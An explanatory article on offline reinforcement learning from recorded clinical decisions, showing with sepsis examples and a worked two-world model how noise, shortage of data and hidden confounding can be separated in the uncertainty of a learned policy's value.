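# Separating noise, shortage of data and hidden confounding in policies learned from recorded decisions

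## Learning a policy from recorded decisions

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that uses a fixed set of recorded decisions to learn a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each situation. The software never tries out actions itself, which makes the method attractive in medicine or driving, where testing a bad rule can kill people. It therefore has to estimate the value of each action from the records, and those estimates can be wrong for three reasons. Outcomes vary by chance, there may be few records of the situation at hand, and whoever made the decisions may have acted on something that nobody wrote down. Collecting more records fixes a shortage of data, but it doesn't help with a reason for acting that is missing from all of them.

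For example, a doctor in intensive care may be treating patients with sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure triggered by an infection. The doctor can give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The chart records blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory values, but not skin colour. The doctor gives the drug sooner after seeing that a patient's skin is grey and mottled, and patients with grey skin die more often whatever the doctor does.

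The picture is simplified, but the concern is common in clinical research. *Etomidate Is Associated with Higher 30-Day Mortality than Ketamine for Emergency Intubation*, a comparison of two anaesthetic drugs in COVID-19 patients, lists bedside judgment at the moment of intubation as an unrecorded factor that may have influenced its results.

### The decision process and its records

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, framed sepsis care as a reinforcement learning problem. They took 19,275 intensive-care patients with 47 recorded features each and divided every stay into four-hour steps. The state $s$ summarizes the patient's condition at one step. The action $a$ combines a dose of vasopressor with a dose of intravenous fluid, each at one of five levels, for 25 possible actions. The reward $r$ is zero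 until the last step, then positive if the patient survived and negative if not. One patient's stay is an episode, and its sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, written $\tau$.

The doctors also followed a policy, although nobody ever wrote it down. This is the behaviour policy, $\pi_b$, and researchers have to estimate it from the choices in the records. The aim is a new policy $\pi$ that does better. To compare actions, the software estimates the action value, or Q-value:

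$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

This is the total future reward expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below one, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward ten steps ahead counts about 90% as much as an immediate one.

So far the patient's skin has no place in the notation. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, a preprint that became a conference paper by Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2024) at ICLR, use a decision process that has one. Each episode has a hidden context $z$, which stays fixed from beginning to end. The doctor knows $z$, and the records omit it. Fixing $z$ is less restrictive than it sounds, because a factor that changes from step to step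 can enter as one long context that lists all its values. The probability of seeing a given trajectory in the records is then an average over $z$:

$$P_{\pi_b}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\nu}\Big[\rho_0(s_0\mid z)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t,z)\,P_r(r_t\mid s_t,a_t,z)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,z)\Big]$$

Here $\nu$ is the distribution of the hidden context, which is how common grey skin is among the patients. The factor $\rho_0$ is the chance that a patient with context $z$ arrives with the first chart $s_0$, and $\pi_b$ is the chance that the doctor, knowing both chart and skin, chooses action $a_t$. $P_r$ is the chance of the reward that followed, and $T$ is the chance that the patient's next chart is $s_{t+1}$. The product runs over every step of the stay up to the last, $H$.

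Even with unlimited records, a researcher would learn only the left-hand side of this equation. The factors on the right all depend on $z$, and the records show them only in combined form. The new policy also has to work without $z$, since it will use the same charts. To predict its performance, a researcher has to replace $\pi_b(a\mid s,z)$ inside the brackets with $\pi(a\mid s)$ and leave everything else unchanged.

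### Confounding, and information that is merely missing

A hidden confounder is a factor missing from the records that influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose a group of patients have identical charts, but half have grey skin, which the charts don't record. The doctor gives a drug to 80% of the grey-skinned patients and 20% of the others. The drug raises survival from 40% to 50% among the grey-skinned patients and from 80% to 90% among the others. But 80% of the treated patients have grey skin, compared with 20% of the untreated. As a result, 58% of treated patients survive and 72% of untreated patients do. A policy learned from these records would withhold the drug, even though it helps both groups.

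The figure of 58% is the observed mean, the average reward among cases where the doctor chose the action. What the policy needs is the interventional value, the average reward if every such patient got the drug, which is 70% (against 60% if nobody did). da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set the two side by side for a single decision. In the notation used here:

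$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]=\sum_z \mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a,z]\,P(z\mid s,a)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,\mathrm{do}(a)]=\sum_z \mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a,z]\,P(z\mid s)$$

The symbol $\mathrm{do}(a)$ stands for imposing the action from outside, whatever the doctor would have chosen. The lines differ only in the weight on each context. The observed mean uses the share of grey patients among those who got the drug (80%), while the interventional value uses their share among all patients with that chart (50%). How much the two can differ depends on how strongly the doctor reacts to $z$. A common measure is the confounding strength $\Gamma$, the largest ratio between the behaviour policy's probabilities of the same action in the same state under two values of the hidden factor. In the example, $\Gamma$ is 80/20, or 4.

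Medical researchers know this pattern as confounding by indication. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care* describes how it arises in intensive care, where doctors give a treatment to some patients because they are sicker, and the treatment then looks harmful. In *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, 53.8% of patients died in hospital when doctors added vasopressin, against 38.1% of those on norepinephrine alone, before any adjustment for how ill they were. The difference does not measure the harm done by vasopressin, and the paper warns that confounding by indication is most acute for this drug.

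Missing information distorts the comparison only if the behaviour policy used it. If the doctor in the invented example decided from the chart alone, without looking at the skin, skin colour would still be missing from the records and would still predict death. But grey patients and others would get the drug at the same rate, so half of the treated patients would be grey, the same share as among all patients, and the observed means would be the correct 70% and 60%.

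The same holds over a whole stay. If $\pi_b$ does not depend on $z$, its factors are the same for every context and can move out in front of the average. Swapping policies is then a matter of multiplication:

$$P_{\pi}(\tau)=P_{\pi_b}(\tau)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The records are enough to estimate everything on the right-hand side, as long as $\pi$ takes no action that the doctors never took. This reweighting, called importance sampling, is a standard tool of off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under one policy to estimate how well a new one would do. When $\pi_b$ depends on $z$, its factors cannot be moved outside the average, so the step fails.

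Missing information also causes other problems. A policy learned without data on the patient's skin will treat grey patients and others alike, and may do worse than a doctor who can see the difference. Methods that work one step at a time may also err, because earlier charts contain information about $z$ that the present chart lacks. These are familiar problems of acting on partial information, and a longer memory helps with them, but it does not fix confounding. Pace and colleagues point out that policies which use the patient's whole history are equally prone to confounding bias, because although the history may help to recover $z$, it also widens the mismatch between the learned policy and the one that produced the data.

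### Whether unlimited records would settle the answer

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited records of the given kind would determine its value. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual conditions for a single yes-or-no treatment. The records must be independent draws from the population of interest. Patients of every description must have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of going without it (overlap). Among patients with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would fare with or without it (unconfoundedness). The doctor who looks at the skin breaks the last condition. Different assumptions about the hidden factor can then fit the same records but give different values for a new policy.

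No statistical check on the records can show that unconfoundedness holds. Gottesman and colleagues say that someone who knows the disease has to judge whether the data include all the important factors. They add that even a factor recorded in the hospital's database can be lost if the researcher's summary of the patient's history omits it. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, reviewed a 2025 reinforcement-learning study, published in a prominent journal, of when to start vasopressin in septic shock. The study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected a marked fall in deaths. Its state had 14 variables. The data did not capture the choice of antibiotics, the results of bacterial cultures or whether doctors had brought the source of the infection under control, all of which could affect both the treatment and the outcome.

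Extra data or extra assumptions can restore identifiability. Randomly assigning the treatment does this by removing the link between $z$ and the action. Without an experiment, researchers look for recorded variables that stand in for the hidden one, or for an instrument, which shifts the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines such variables across several datasets when no single dataset is enough. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on the confounding and computes a range of answers rather than a single one. Pace and colleagues study the case where none of these aids is available.

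### Three kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in outcomes due to chance, given everything the model takes into account. For example, two patients with the same chart and the same skin may get the same dose, and only one of them dies.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. If the records include only six patients of a certain kind, many different parameter values fit their data about equally well. The range of values that fit narrows as more records of similar patients are added.

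Confounding-induced uncertainty is uncertainty about what would happen if we acted differently. It is defined as the disagreement among compatible world models about a policy's value. A compatible world model is a full account of the hidden factor, behaviour policy, rewards and transitions that reproduces the distribution of the records. The same records could fit a model in which the drug works and doctors give it to the patients who look worst, or one in which the drug is harmful and patients' appearance plays no part. Pace and colleagues named this uncertainty "delphic" in the 2023 preprint, using the word to mean ambiguous and opaque. Their formula splits the total variance of a Q-value into parts due to noise, shortage of data and hidden confounding, but it requires assigning probabilities to the world models first.

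The name was new, but the distinction had a precedent in research on treatment effects. Jesson and colleagues had already separated "insufficient context", their term for hidden confounding, from a lack of similar patients and a lack of overlap. They measured the latter two through epistemic uncertainty, by drawing many models that fit the data and seeing where they disagree. This can miss hidden confounding, because the models agree near the data even though confounding can make them all wrong there. Aleatoric uncertainty is no better at detecting it. A hidden confounder adds unexplained variation to the outcomes, but without further assumptions this generally cannot be distinguished from variation due to chance.

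Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty more data can remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small example to show that this depends on which data are added. A single coin toss permanently fixes the label in region B, but every training record comes from region A, where the labels are unrelated to the toss. More records from A don't reduce the uncertainty about B's label at all, though a single record from B would remove it. The example has no confounder. The same problem arises in hospital records if no doctor ever gave a drug to a certain kind of patient. So when uncertainty fails to shrink as records accumulate, possible explanations include confounding and a gap in coverage. Here, "epistemic" refers only to the uncertainty that more records of the same kind would remove.

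### Pessimism

Scarce data are especially harmful in offline reinforcement learning because the algorithm chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Estimates for rarely tried actions have the largest errors, so the algorithm tends to choose actions whose value is overestimated. Gottesman and colleagues saw this in their learned policies, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while no comparable patients had gone untreated. The algorithm therefore favoured an option that doctors rarely or never chose over treatments with known poor results. The records included severity, so this error could occur without a hidden confounder.

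The usual answer is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions whose value is uncertain so that the policy avoids them. Liao and colleagues apply this idea by ranking policies on the low end of a confidence range instead of the best guess. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, during training lowers the values of actions that the records do not support.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, applied conservative Q-learning to the records of 3,070 intensive-care patients to learn a policy for steroid doses. They estimate that the policy has an expected return of 1.94, against 1.84 for the doctors. They also caution that the method cannot remove residual confounding, and that their data may miss factors such as clinicians' judgment. The method is pessimistic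 about actions with few records, but a confounded action can be among the most common in the database, and its estimated value can be precise but wrong. The learned policy gives steroids to 55% of patients on the first day, whereas the doctors gave them to 63%. This difference could arise because the doctors overprescribed or because they tended to give steroids to the patients who looked worst.

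## A worked example in which two models fit the same data and disagree

Two actions and two possible outcomes are enough to construct two world models that fit the same data but disagree about which action is better. The example below uses invented numbers and follows the pattern of a three-action example that Pace and colleagues published and later tested in simulation.

Doctors treat patients whose charts all look the same. Each patient gets action A or action B once, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. In the records, doctors chose each action half the time, and the observed mean reward was 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. For the moment, assume there are so many records that these figures are exact.

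### Two worlds behind the same records

World 1 has no hidden factor. The doctors in effect chose treatments at random, so the patients who got A were no different from the rest. If everyone got A, the mean reward would be 0.6.

In World 2, every patient has a hidden factor $z$, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The doctors can see it. They choose A with probability 0.9 when $z=1$ and 0.1 when $z=0$, a confounding strength $\Gamma$ of 9. A's mean reward is 0.65 when $z=1$ and only 0.15 when $z=0$, while B's is 0.5 for everyone. The doctors in this world are good at their job: they can tell who responds to A, and they mostly give it to those patients. For 2,000 patients, World 2 predicts these averages:

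| Patients | Got A | Recovered after A | Got B | Recovered after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z=1$ | 900 | 585 | 100 | 50 |
| $z=0$ | 100 | 15 | 900 | 450 |
| All (what the records show) | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 500 |

The records omit $z$, so they contain only the bottom row, and World 1 predicts exactly the same row. In terms of probabilities, 90% of the patients who got A have $z=1$, and A's observed mean in World 2 is

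$$0.9\times 0.65+0.1\times 0.15=0.585+0.015=0.6$$

The two worlds have the same full distribution of records, as well as the same averages. A record can take only four forms, and each has the same probability in both worlds: 0.30 for A with recovery, 0.20 for A without, 0.25 for B with recovery, and 0.25 for B without.

The worlds disagree about what would happen if everyone got A. In World 2, half of all patients have $z=1$, so the interventional value of A is

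$$0.5\times 0.65+0.5\times 0.15=0.40$$

B is still worth 0.5. The better action is therefore A in World 1 and B in World 2, and a policy that always chose A would cure 1,200 of the 2,000 patients in World 1 and 800 in World 2. The gap of 0.2 between A's observed mean and its value in World 2 is the product of two differences, $(0.9-0.5)\times(0.65-0.15)$. The first is how much the doctors' choices raised the share of $z=1$ patients among those who got A, and the second is how much higher A's cure rate is for $z=1$ patients than for $z=0$ patients.

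The doctors' own policy has an average reward of 0.55 in both worlds, since that is the average in the records. In World 1, always choosing A would improve on it. In World 2, any policy that uses only the chart would average at most 0.5, which is worse than the doctors. Choosing by coin toss in World 2 would keep the overall frequencies of A and B the same but lower the average to 0.45, because it would no longer match the treatment to the patient.

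The two models disagree about how the half of patients who got B would have done under A, which nobody observed. In World 1, 60% of them would have recovered with A. In World 2, only 10% of them have $z=1$, so $0.1\times0.65+0.9\times0.15$, or 20%, would have recovered. *Flexible sensitivity analysis for observational studies without observable implications* (Franks, D'Amour and Feller, 2018) similarly splits the distribution of outcomes into a part that the data determine and a part that they give no information about. Unconfoundedness is the assumption that the two parts are alike.

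Other worlds also fit the same records. *A Semiparametric Approach to Model-based Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Studies* (2019) counts seven unknowns in a model with a yes-or-no treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and a hidden factor, but the records determine only three numbers. In a third world, identical to World 2 except that A's mean reward is 0.57 when $z=1$ and 0.87 when $z=0$, the observed mean is again 0.6, but A is worth 0.72. The observed mean is too low because the doctors there give A mainly to the patients who do less well on it, and the records alone don't show whether the observed mean is too low or too high.

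A single pair of models that agree on the observed distribution but differ under intervention is enough to prove that an effect is not identifiable. Finding such a pair is also how researchers usually prove it, according to *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012).

### Splitting the variance of the next reward

Real records are limited, so a shortage of data adds uncertainty too. Suppose the records contain $n$ uses of A, with a mean reward of 0.6, and the next patient will get A regardless of what a doctor would have chosen. How uncertain is that patient's reward?

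Write $m$ for the true observed mean, the figure that unlimited records would give. The estimate of 0.6 has a variance of about $0.6\times0.4/n$, or $0.24/n$. Each world turns $m$ into a value $q$ for A by a fixed correction: World 1 leaves it alone, and World 2 subtracts 0.2. Fixing the correction means treating the strength of the confounding within each world as known. Only $m$ remains to be learned from the data. The two worlds get equal weights, $P(w)=0.5$ each. The split that Pace and colleagues prove in general then takes this form for a single reward:

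$$\mathrm{Var}(r)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[\mathrm{Var}(q\mid w)]}_{\text{shortage of data}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[q\mid w])}_{\text{confounding}}$$

With $n=100$, the middle term is $0.24/100=0.0024$ in both worlds, because subtracting a constant does not change a variance. For the last term, A is at 0.6 in one world and 0.4 in the other. Each is 0.1 away from their average of 0.5, so the variance is $0.1^2=0.01$. For the noise term, a reward of 0 or 1 with chance $q$ of being 1 has variance $q(1-q)$, which is 0.24 at both $q=0.6$ and $q=0.4$. Since $q$ is itself uncertain, the average of $q(1-q)$ is lower by the variance of $q$, 0.0024, which leaves 0.2376.

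| Part of the variance | $n=100$ | $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.2376 | 0.239976 |
| Shortage of data | 0.0024 | 0.000024 |
| Confounding | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With a hundred times as many records, the middle term, which measures the shortage of data, falls to a hundredth of its size, and the confounding term stays the same. The total also stays at 0.25, because the next patient has an even chance of recovering when averaged over the worlds, and a yes-or-no outcome with even odds has a variance of 0.25. The noise term therefore grows by as much as the middle term shrinks. In World 2 the noise term also includes differences between patients with $z=1$ and $z=0$, which a doctor who could see $z$ would not attribute to chance.

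Noise makes up more than 95% of the total but hardly affects the choice of action, because it largely averages out over many patients. If 1,000 patients got A, about 600 would recover in World 1 and 400 in World 2, and chance would typically shift either count by about 15. The confounding term is only 4% of the total, but it corresponds to the difference of 200 recoveries between the two worlds. It exceeds the term for shortage of data once A has been recorded more than 24 times.

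With equal weights on the two worlds, A and B both have an average value of 0.5. B has no confounding term, because its value is the same in both worlds, so even slight pessimism about confounding would make B the better choice. Giving World 1 more weight would raise A's average above B's.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, found the same pattern in real data, using ranges of possible values instead of variances. They separate the part of a range that more records might remove from the part that, with high probability, more records would leave in place. In one test, they used about 92,000 family records to estimate what share of mothers would work if they all had more than two children. Going from 1,000 records to the full set shrank the removable part from a width of 0.16 to 0.04. The lasting part ran from 0.20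 to 0.87 with 1,000 records and from 0.14 to 0.87 with the full set. It grew because their method counts a value as lasting only if it is possible under every distribution that the sample leaves plausible, and a larger sample leaves fewer of those. The share of mothers who actually worked still lay inside the range, so it was impossible to tell from the records whether a larger family raises or lowers employment. Their method requires a causal diagram, drawn in advance, of which variables may affect each other and where hidden factors may act.

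### What an ensemble would report

Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble, a set of neural networks that differ in their random starting points or in the sample of records they train on.

Suppose each network takes the action as input and is trained to predict the reward in the records. By the usual measures of error, the best prediction for A is the average reward among the patients who got A, which is 0.6 in both worlds. With 10,000 recorded uses of A and a fresh sample of the records for each network, the predictions would scatter around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Anyone who took this spread as the uncertainty about A's value would be nearly certain that A beats B. If World 2 is true, the estimate is off by 0.2, about 40 times the standard deviation. More networks would not change this, and more records would only pull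 the predictions closer to 0.6.

The ensemble has estimated the observed mean correctly, but the new policy depends on the interventional value. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call this the difference between seeing and doing. They reject the idea that more data, memory and computation would eventually solve every decision problem.

Larger networks don't help either. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that represent a whole causal model, including hidden factors. It proves that these networks can reproduce any causal model whose recorded variables take finitely many values, including its response to interventions. It also shows that for almost every true model, some network matches the observed distribution perfectly but gets interventions wrong. Training on the records gives no reason to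 expect the right network rather than one of the others. Researchers have to add assumptions about the causal structure to narrow the choice.

Ensembles can also miss errors unrelated to confounding. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that disagreement among networks captures variance but not bias, an error that all the networks share. In their demonstration, an ensemble failed to learn a rapidly changing curve, and its members agreed with each other where they were wrong. The noise estimate there was too high because it included the networks' own errors. Comparing the predictions with the data could therefore reveal the bias. The same check would find no error in the two-action example, because the ensemble's predictions match the records and its noise estimate of 0.24 is right in both worlds.

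### Why held-out records cannot choose between the worlds

Researchers normally compare models by checking which one better predicts records that were set aside. That test can't separate these two worlds, because every held-out record takes one of the four forms listed above, and both worlds give each form the same probability. The likelihood ratio between the worlds is therefore exactly 1, however many records there are. Updating by Bayes' rule leaves the weights on the two worlds unchanged, so those weights have to come from outside the records.

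No test based on the records can distinguish the two worlds, because any statistic computed from them has the same distribution in both. *Discussion of Likelihood Inference for Models with Unobservables* (2010) describes a parallel result for missing data, which Molenberghs and colleagues studied in detail. Any model in which the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself has a counterpart in which it depends only on what was observed, and the two fit the observed data equally well. World 1 is the counterpart of World 2 in this sense, where the missing values are each patient's result under the action not taken.

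When fit seems to favour one world, that result may depend on an assumption about the shape of the outcomes. In an example from Franks and colleagues, a hidden factor takes two values and a continuous outcome follows a bell curve within each group. The hidden factor then leaves two humps in the recorded outcomes. Most wrong guesses about its strength fit badly, and an analyst could reject the absence of confounding on fit alone. If the analyst drops the bell-curve assumption, a world with no hidden factor, where chance alone produces two humps, would fit equally well. The problem is so plain in the two-action example because rewards of 0 or 1 have no shape to make assumptions about.

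Several decisions per patient can mislead in a similar way. If doctors treated everyone twice and $z$ stayed the same, they would repeat their first choice 82% of the time in World 2 and 50% of the time in World 1, so the records would soon rule out one of the two. But World 1 could be replaced by another world without a hidden factor, in which the second choice and its result depend on the first choice and its result. Such a world can reproduce any pattern across the two decisions, and the value of A at the first decision is still 0.6 in it. To rule it out, we have to assume something about how a patient's earlier treatment affects later visits, for example that it has no effect.

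A small experiment could distinguish the two worlds, which the existing records cannot. If 100 randomly chosen patients got A, about 60 would recover in World 1 and about 40 in World 2, each with a standard deviation of 5. Recording $z$ would also help. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) notes that uncertainty from hidden confounding may shrink when researchers measure a factor they had missed. In World 2, the data on $z$ would show that doctors gave A to 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and that A's results differed sharply between the groups. The absence of this pattern would rule out World 2, but not a world in which the doctors were acting on something else.

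## What the variance formula proves and what it assumes

The split in the two-action example is a special case of a theorem that Pace and colleagues prove for any policy and any number of decisions per patient. The proof is a few lines of algebra and is correct. It takes as given a set of worlds with a probability for each, and a choice of what may vary within a world. Records of past decisions cannot fully determine either of these, and the sizes of the terms in the split depend on both.

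### The definition and the proof

Pace and colleagues define a compatible world, written $w$, as a list of six ingredients. The first is the set of values the hidden factor $z$ can take. The other five are the distributions in the earlier formula for a trajectory's probability, which cover the hidden factor, the first chart, the doctors' choices, the rewards and the next chart. The list counts as compatible if the formula gives every trajectory the same probability as in the records. Worlds can differ even in how many values $z$ takes, as World 1 and World 2 do.

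The theorem then needs three layers of randomness. The worlds have a distribution $P(w)$, which Pace and colleagues describe only as "some distribution". Within a world, the value function has parameters $\theta$, and a limited set of records leaves a distribution over them. With $w$ and $\theta$ both fixed, $Q$ is still a random draw, for example from a normal distribution whose spread $\sigma$ stands for the randomness of the environment. For any policy, their Theorem 4.2 gives

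$$\mathrm{Var}(Q)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(Q\mid\theta,w)\mid w]\big]}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid\theta,w]\mid w)\big]}_{\text{shortage of data}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid w]\big)}_{\text{confounding}}$$

The proof uses the law of total variance twice. For any quantity $X$ with a finite variance and any other random quantity $Y$, the law is

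$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid Y)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y])$$

It holds because the first part equals $\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y]^2\big]$ and the second equals $\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y]^2\big]-\mathbb{E}[X]^2$. Adding them cancels the middle expression and leaves the variance of $X$. Taking $Q$ for $X$ and the world for $Y$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q)=\mathbb{E}_w[\mathrm{Var}(Q\mid w)]+\mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[Q\mid w])$$

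The last part is already the confounding term. Applying the law again within a single world, with $\theta$ in place of $Y$, splits $\mathrm{Var}(Q\mid w)$ into the average noise and the variance due to uncertain parameters. Averaging both over the worlds completes the proof.

These steps don't rely on the compatibility of the worlds or on a hidden factor. The formula would also hold if $w$ were the hospital a patient came from or the random seed of a neural network. The theorem guarantees that the terms add up to the total, but the last term measures confounding only if $w$ ranges over the right worlds.

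### Three limiting cases

Pace and colleagues check the formula in three extreme cases. With unlimited records and no confounding, the parameters and the world both converge to the truth, and only the noise term remains. With a small data set, outcomes that involve no chance and only one compatible world, only the term for shortage of data remains. With unlimited records, outcomes that involve no chance and several compatible worlds, only the confounding term remains.

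This last case depends on what $Q$ stands for. Suppose $Q$ is a single patient's reward after one decision, as in the two-action example, and that in each world A gives every patient with this chart the same reward. The patients who got A in the records must then have had that reward, so all compatible worlds agree on it and the confounding term is zero. Confounding can only arise if patients respond differently to A, and those differences look like noise to anyone who cannot see $z$.

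If $Q$ is an average over patients, as an action value usually is, the confounding term can be the only one left. But such an average contains no noise from individual outcomes, so the first extreme would have no variance. Neither reading of $Q$ produces all three cases as described. This doesn't affect the algebra, but anyone who reports a noise term should say whose outcomes it describes.

### What the world weights decide

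The confounding term depends on the weights the analyst chose for the compatible worlds, because records never change those weights. In the two-action example, A's value differs by 0.2 between the two worlds, and B is worth 0.5 in both. If World 1 has weight $p$, the confounding term is $p(1-p)\times0.2^2$.

| Weight on World 1 | Average value of A | Confounding term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.598 | 0.0004 |
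| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.0036 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.0036 |

The confounding term is the same whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, although A has the higher average in one case and B in the other. In the top row, the variance barely reflects a possible drop of 0.2, even though World 2 still fits the data just as well.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on which worlds are listed. If we add the third world from the earlier example, where A is worth 0.72, and give each world a weight of one third, the confounding term rises to 0.0174. If we instead list nine minor variants of World 1 and list World 2 once, equal weights have nearly the same effect as giving World 1 a weight of 0.9.

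Pace and colleagues argue that their method needs less expert judgment than sensitivity analysis, in which a specialist has to set a limit on the confounding. They say that their method's settings, such as the number of world models and the strength of the penalty, can be determined by practical, quantitative means. But the weights on the models are also a setting, and they can't be determined by measuring fit. Pace and colleagues use a plain variance across the models they train, which gives equal weight to whatever models the training produced.

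Statisticians and economists know the problem from Bayesian work on partially identified models, where the data can only narrow a quantity to a range. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that, in the limit, the data only locate the range, and the prior determines how probability spreads within it. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to priors. If several parameter values give the data the same likelihood, the data cannot distinguish between priors that differ only in how they divide weight among those values.

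The data can affect the range and, slightly, the shape of the distribution inside it. In *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, Gustafson (2011) studied a randomised trial in which some patients ignore their assignment, and found cases with the same range for the treatment effect but different distributions inside it. Gustafson measured the value of this extra information by how much it raised the probability density at the true effect, which was typically 2.4%. In a second example, about a gene and an environmental exposure, the gain was negligible.

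### When weights appear to learn from data

Weights can also move when each "world" is a family of models with free parameters. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, gives an example from an HIV survey of 787 people, with 699 negative results, 52 positive results and 36 missing ones. One model assumes that missingness is unrelated to HIV status, and the other allows any relationship. No one can tell from the records which is right, yet the weights moved from 0.5 each to 0.79 for the first model and 0.21 for the second.

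The shift came from the priors. The less restrictive model's prior favoured middling shares of missing results, while the other model's prior made every share equally likely. Only about 5% of the results were missing, so the second prior fitted better. Gustafson shows more generally that, with unlimited data, the ratio of two such weights is multiplied by the ratio of the models' prior densities at the true values of whatever can be learned from the records. If both models allow those values, this factor is finite and may provide little evidence about whether the untestable assumption holds. A change in world weights during training is therefore weak evidence about confounding unless the analyst can trace it to something other than the priors.

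Gustafson also tested whether guessed weights help. In a calculation with unlimited data, an analyst put half the weight on the assumption about missing results. The typical error was 16% lower than under the less restrictive model alone if the assumption held in half of all cases, and 12% higher if it never held. In another example, where the recorded outcomes might be wrong, the same strategy lowered the error by 25% or raised it by 45%. Weights based on sound medical knowledge could improve a decision, but poor ones could make it worse than using no weights.

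Instead of relying on a single set of weights, one can report how far the weights would have to move to change the conclusion. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2022) do this for a standard model of monetary policy. Concluding that output falls after a monetary policy shock requires a prior probability above 0.28 that prices do not react to the shock immediately. In the two-action example, A has the higher average only if World 1 gets more than half the weight, so the threshold is 0.5. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026) similarly recommends recomputing the result over a grid of assumed confounding strengths. One can also use a whole set of priors, as Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) describe in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*. Intervals that cover every allowed world need no weights at all.

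### Where a world ends and a parameter begins

The middle term, for shortage of data, is zero if the definition of a compatible world is taken literally. Such a world specifies every reward and transition probability, so each policy has a single expected value in it and no parameters are left to estimate. The term can be nonzero only if $w$ specifies less, as in the two-action example, where each world was a fixed correction to an observed mean that still had to be estimated.

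The analyst could draw the line elsewhere. Suppose a single world is "two hidden groups, equally common, with doctors giving A to 90% of one and 10% of the other". Its parameters are A's mean reward in each group, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$. Unlimited records establish only that

$$0.9\,\mu_1+0.1\,\mu_0=0.6$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. Solving it for $\mu_1$ gives the interventional value of A:

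$$q=0.5\,\mu_1+0.5\,\mu_0=\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{4}{9}\,\mu_0$$

Since $\mu_0$ can be anything from 0 to 1, $q$ can be anything from 0.33 to 0.78. If all values of both means were equally likely beforehand, $\mu_0$ is still uniform between 0 and 1 after unlimited records, so the variance of $q$ never falls below $(4/9)^2/12$, or about 0.0165.

This is the general pattern in Gustafson's work on such models, including the 2020 paper. He separates the parameters into $\phi$, which determines the distribution of the records, and $\lambda$, which has no effect on it. The distribution of $\lambda$ given $\phi$ is the same in the posterior as in the prior, whatever the data. Here $\phi$ is A's observed mean and $\lambda$ is $\mu_0$.

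Now combine the two-group model with World 1, where nobody differs and A is worth 0.6, and suppose each has a weight of 0.5. With unlimited records, the variance of A's value is 0.0087, but it can appear under either label:

| What counts as a world | Shortage of data | Confounding |
|---|---|---|
| The two-group model as a whole | 0.0082 | 0.0005 |
| Each pair of mean rewards that fits | 0 | 0.0087 |

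The second row follows the definition. An analyst who fits one two-group model and attributes the spread of its parameters to a shortage of data would instead report the first row, and so would mistake almost all the confounding for uncertainty that more records should remove.

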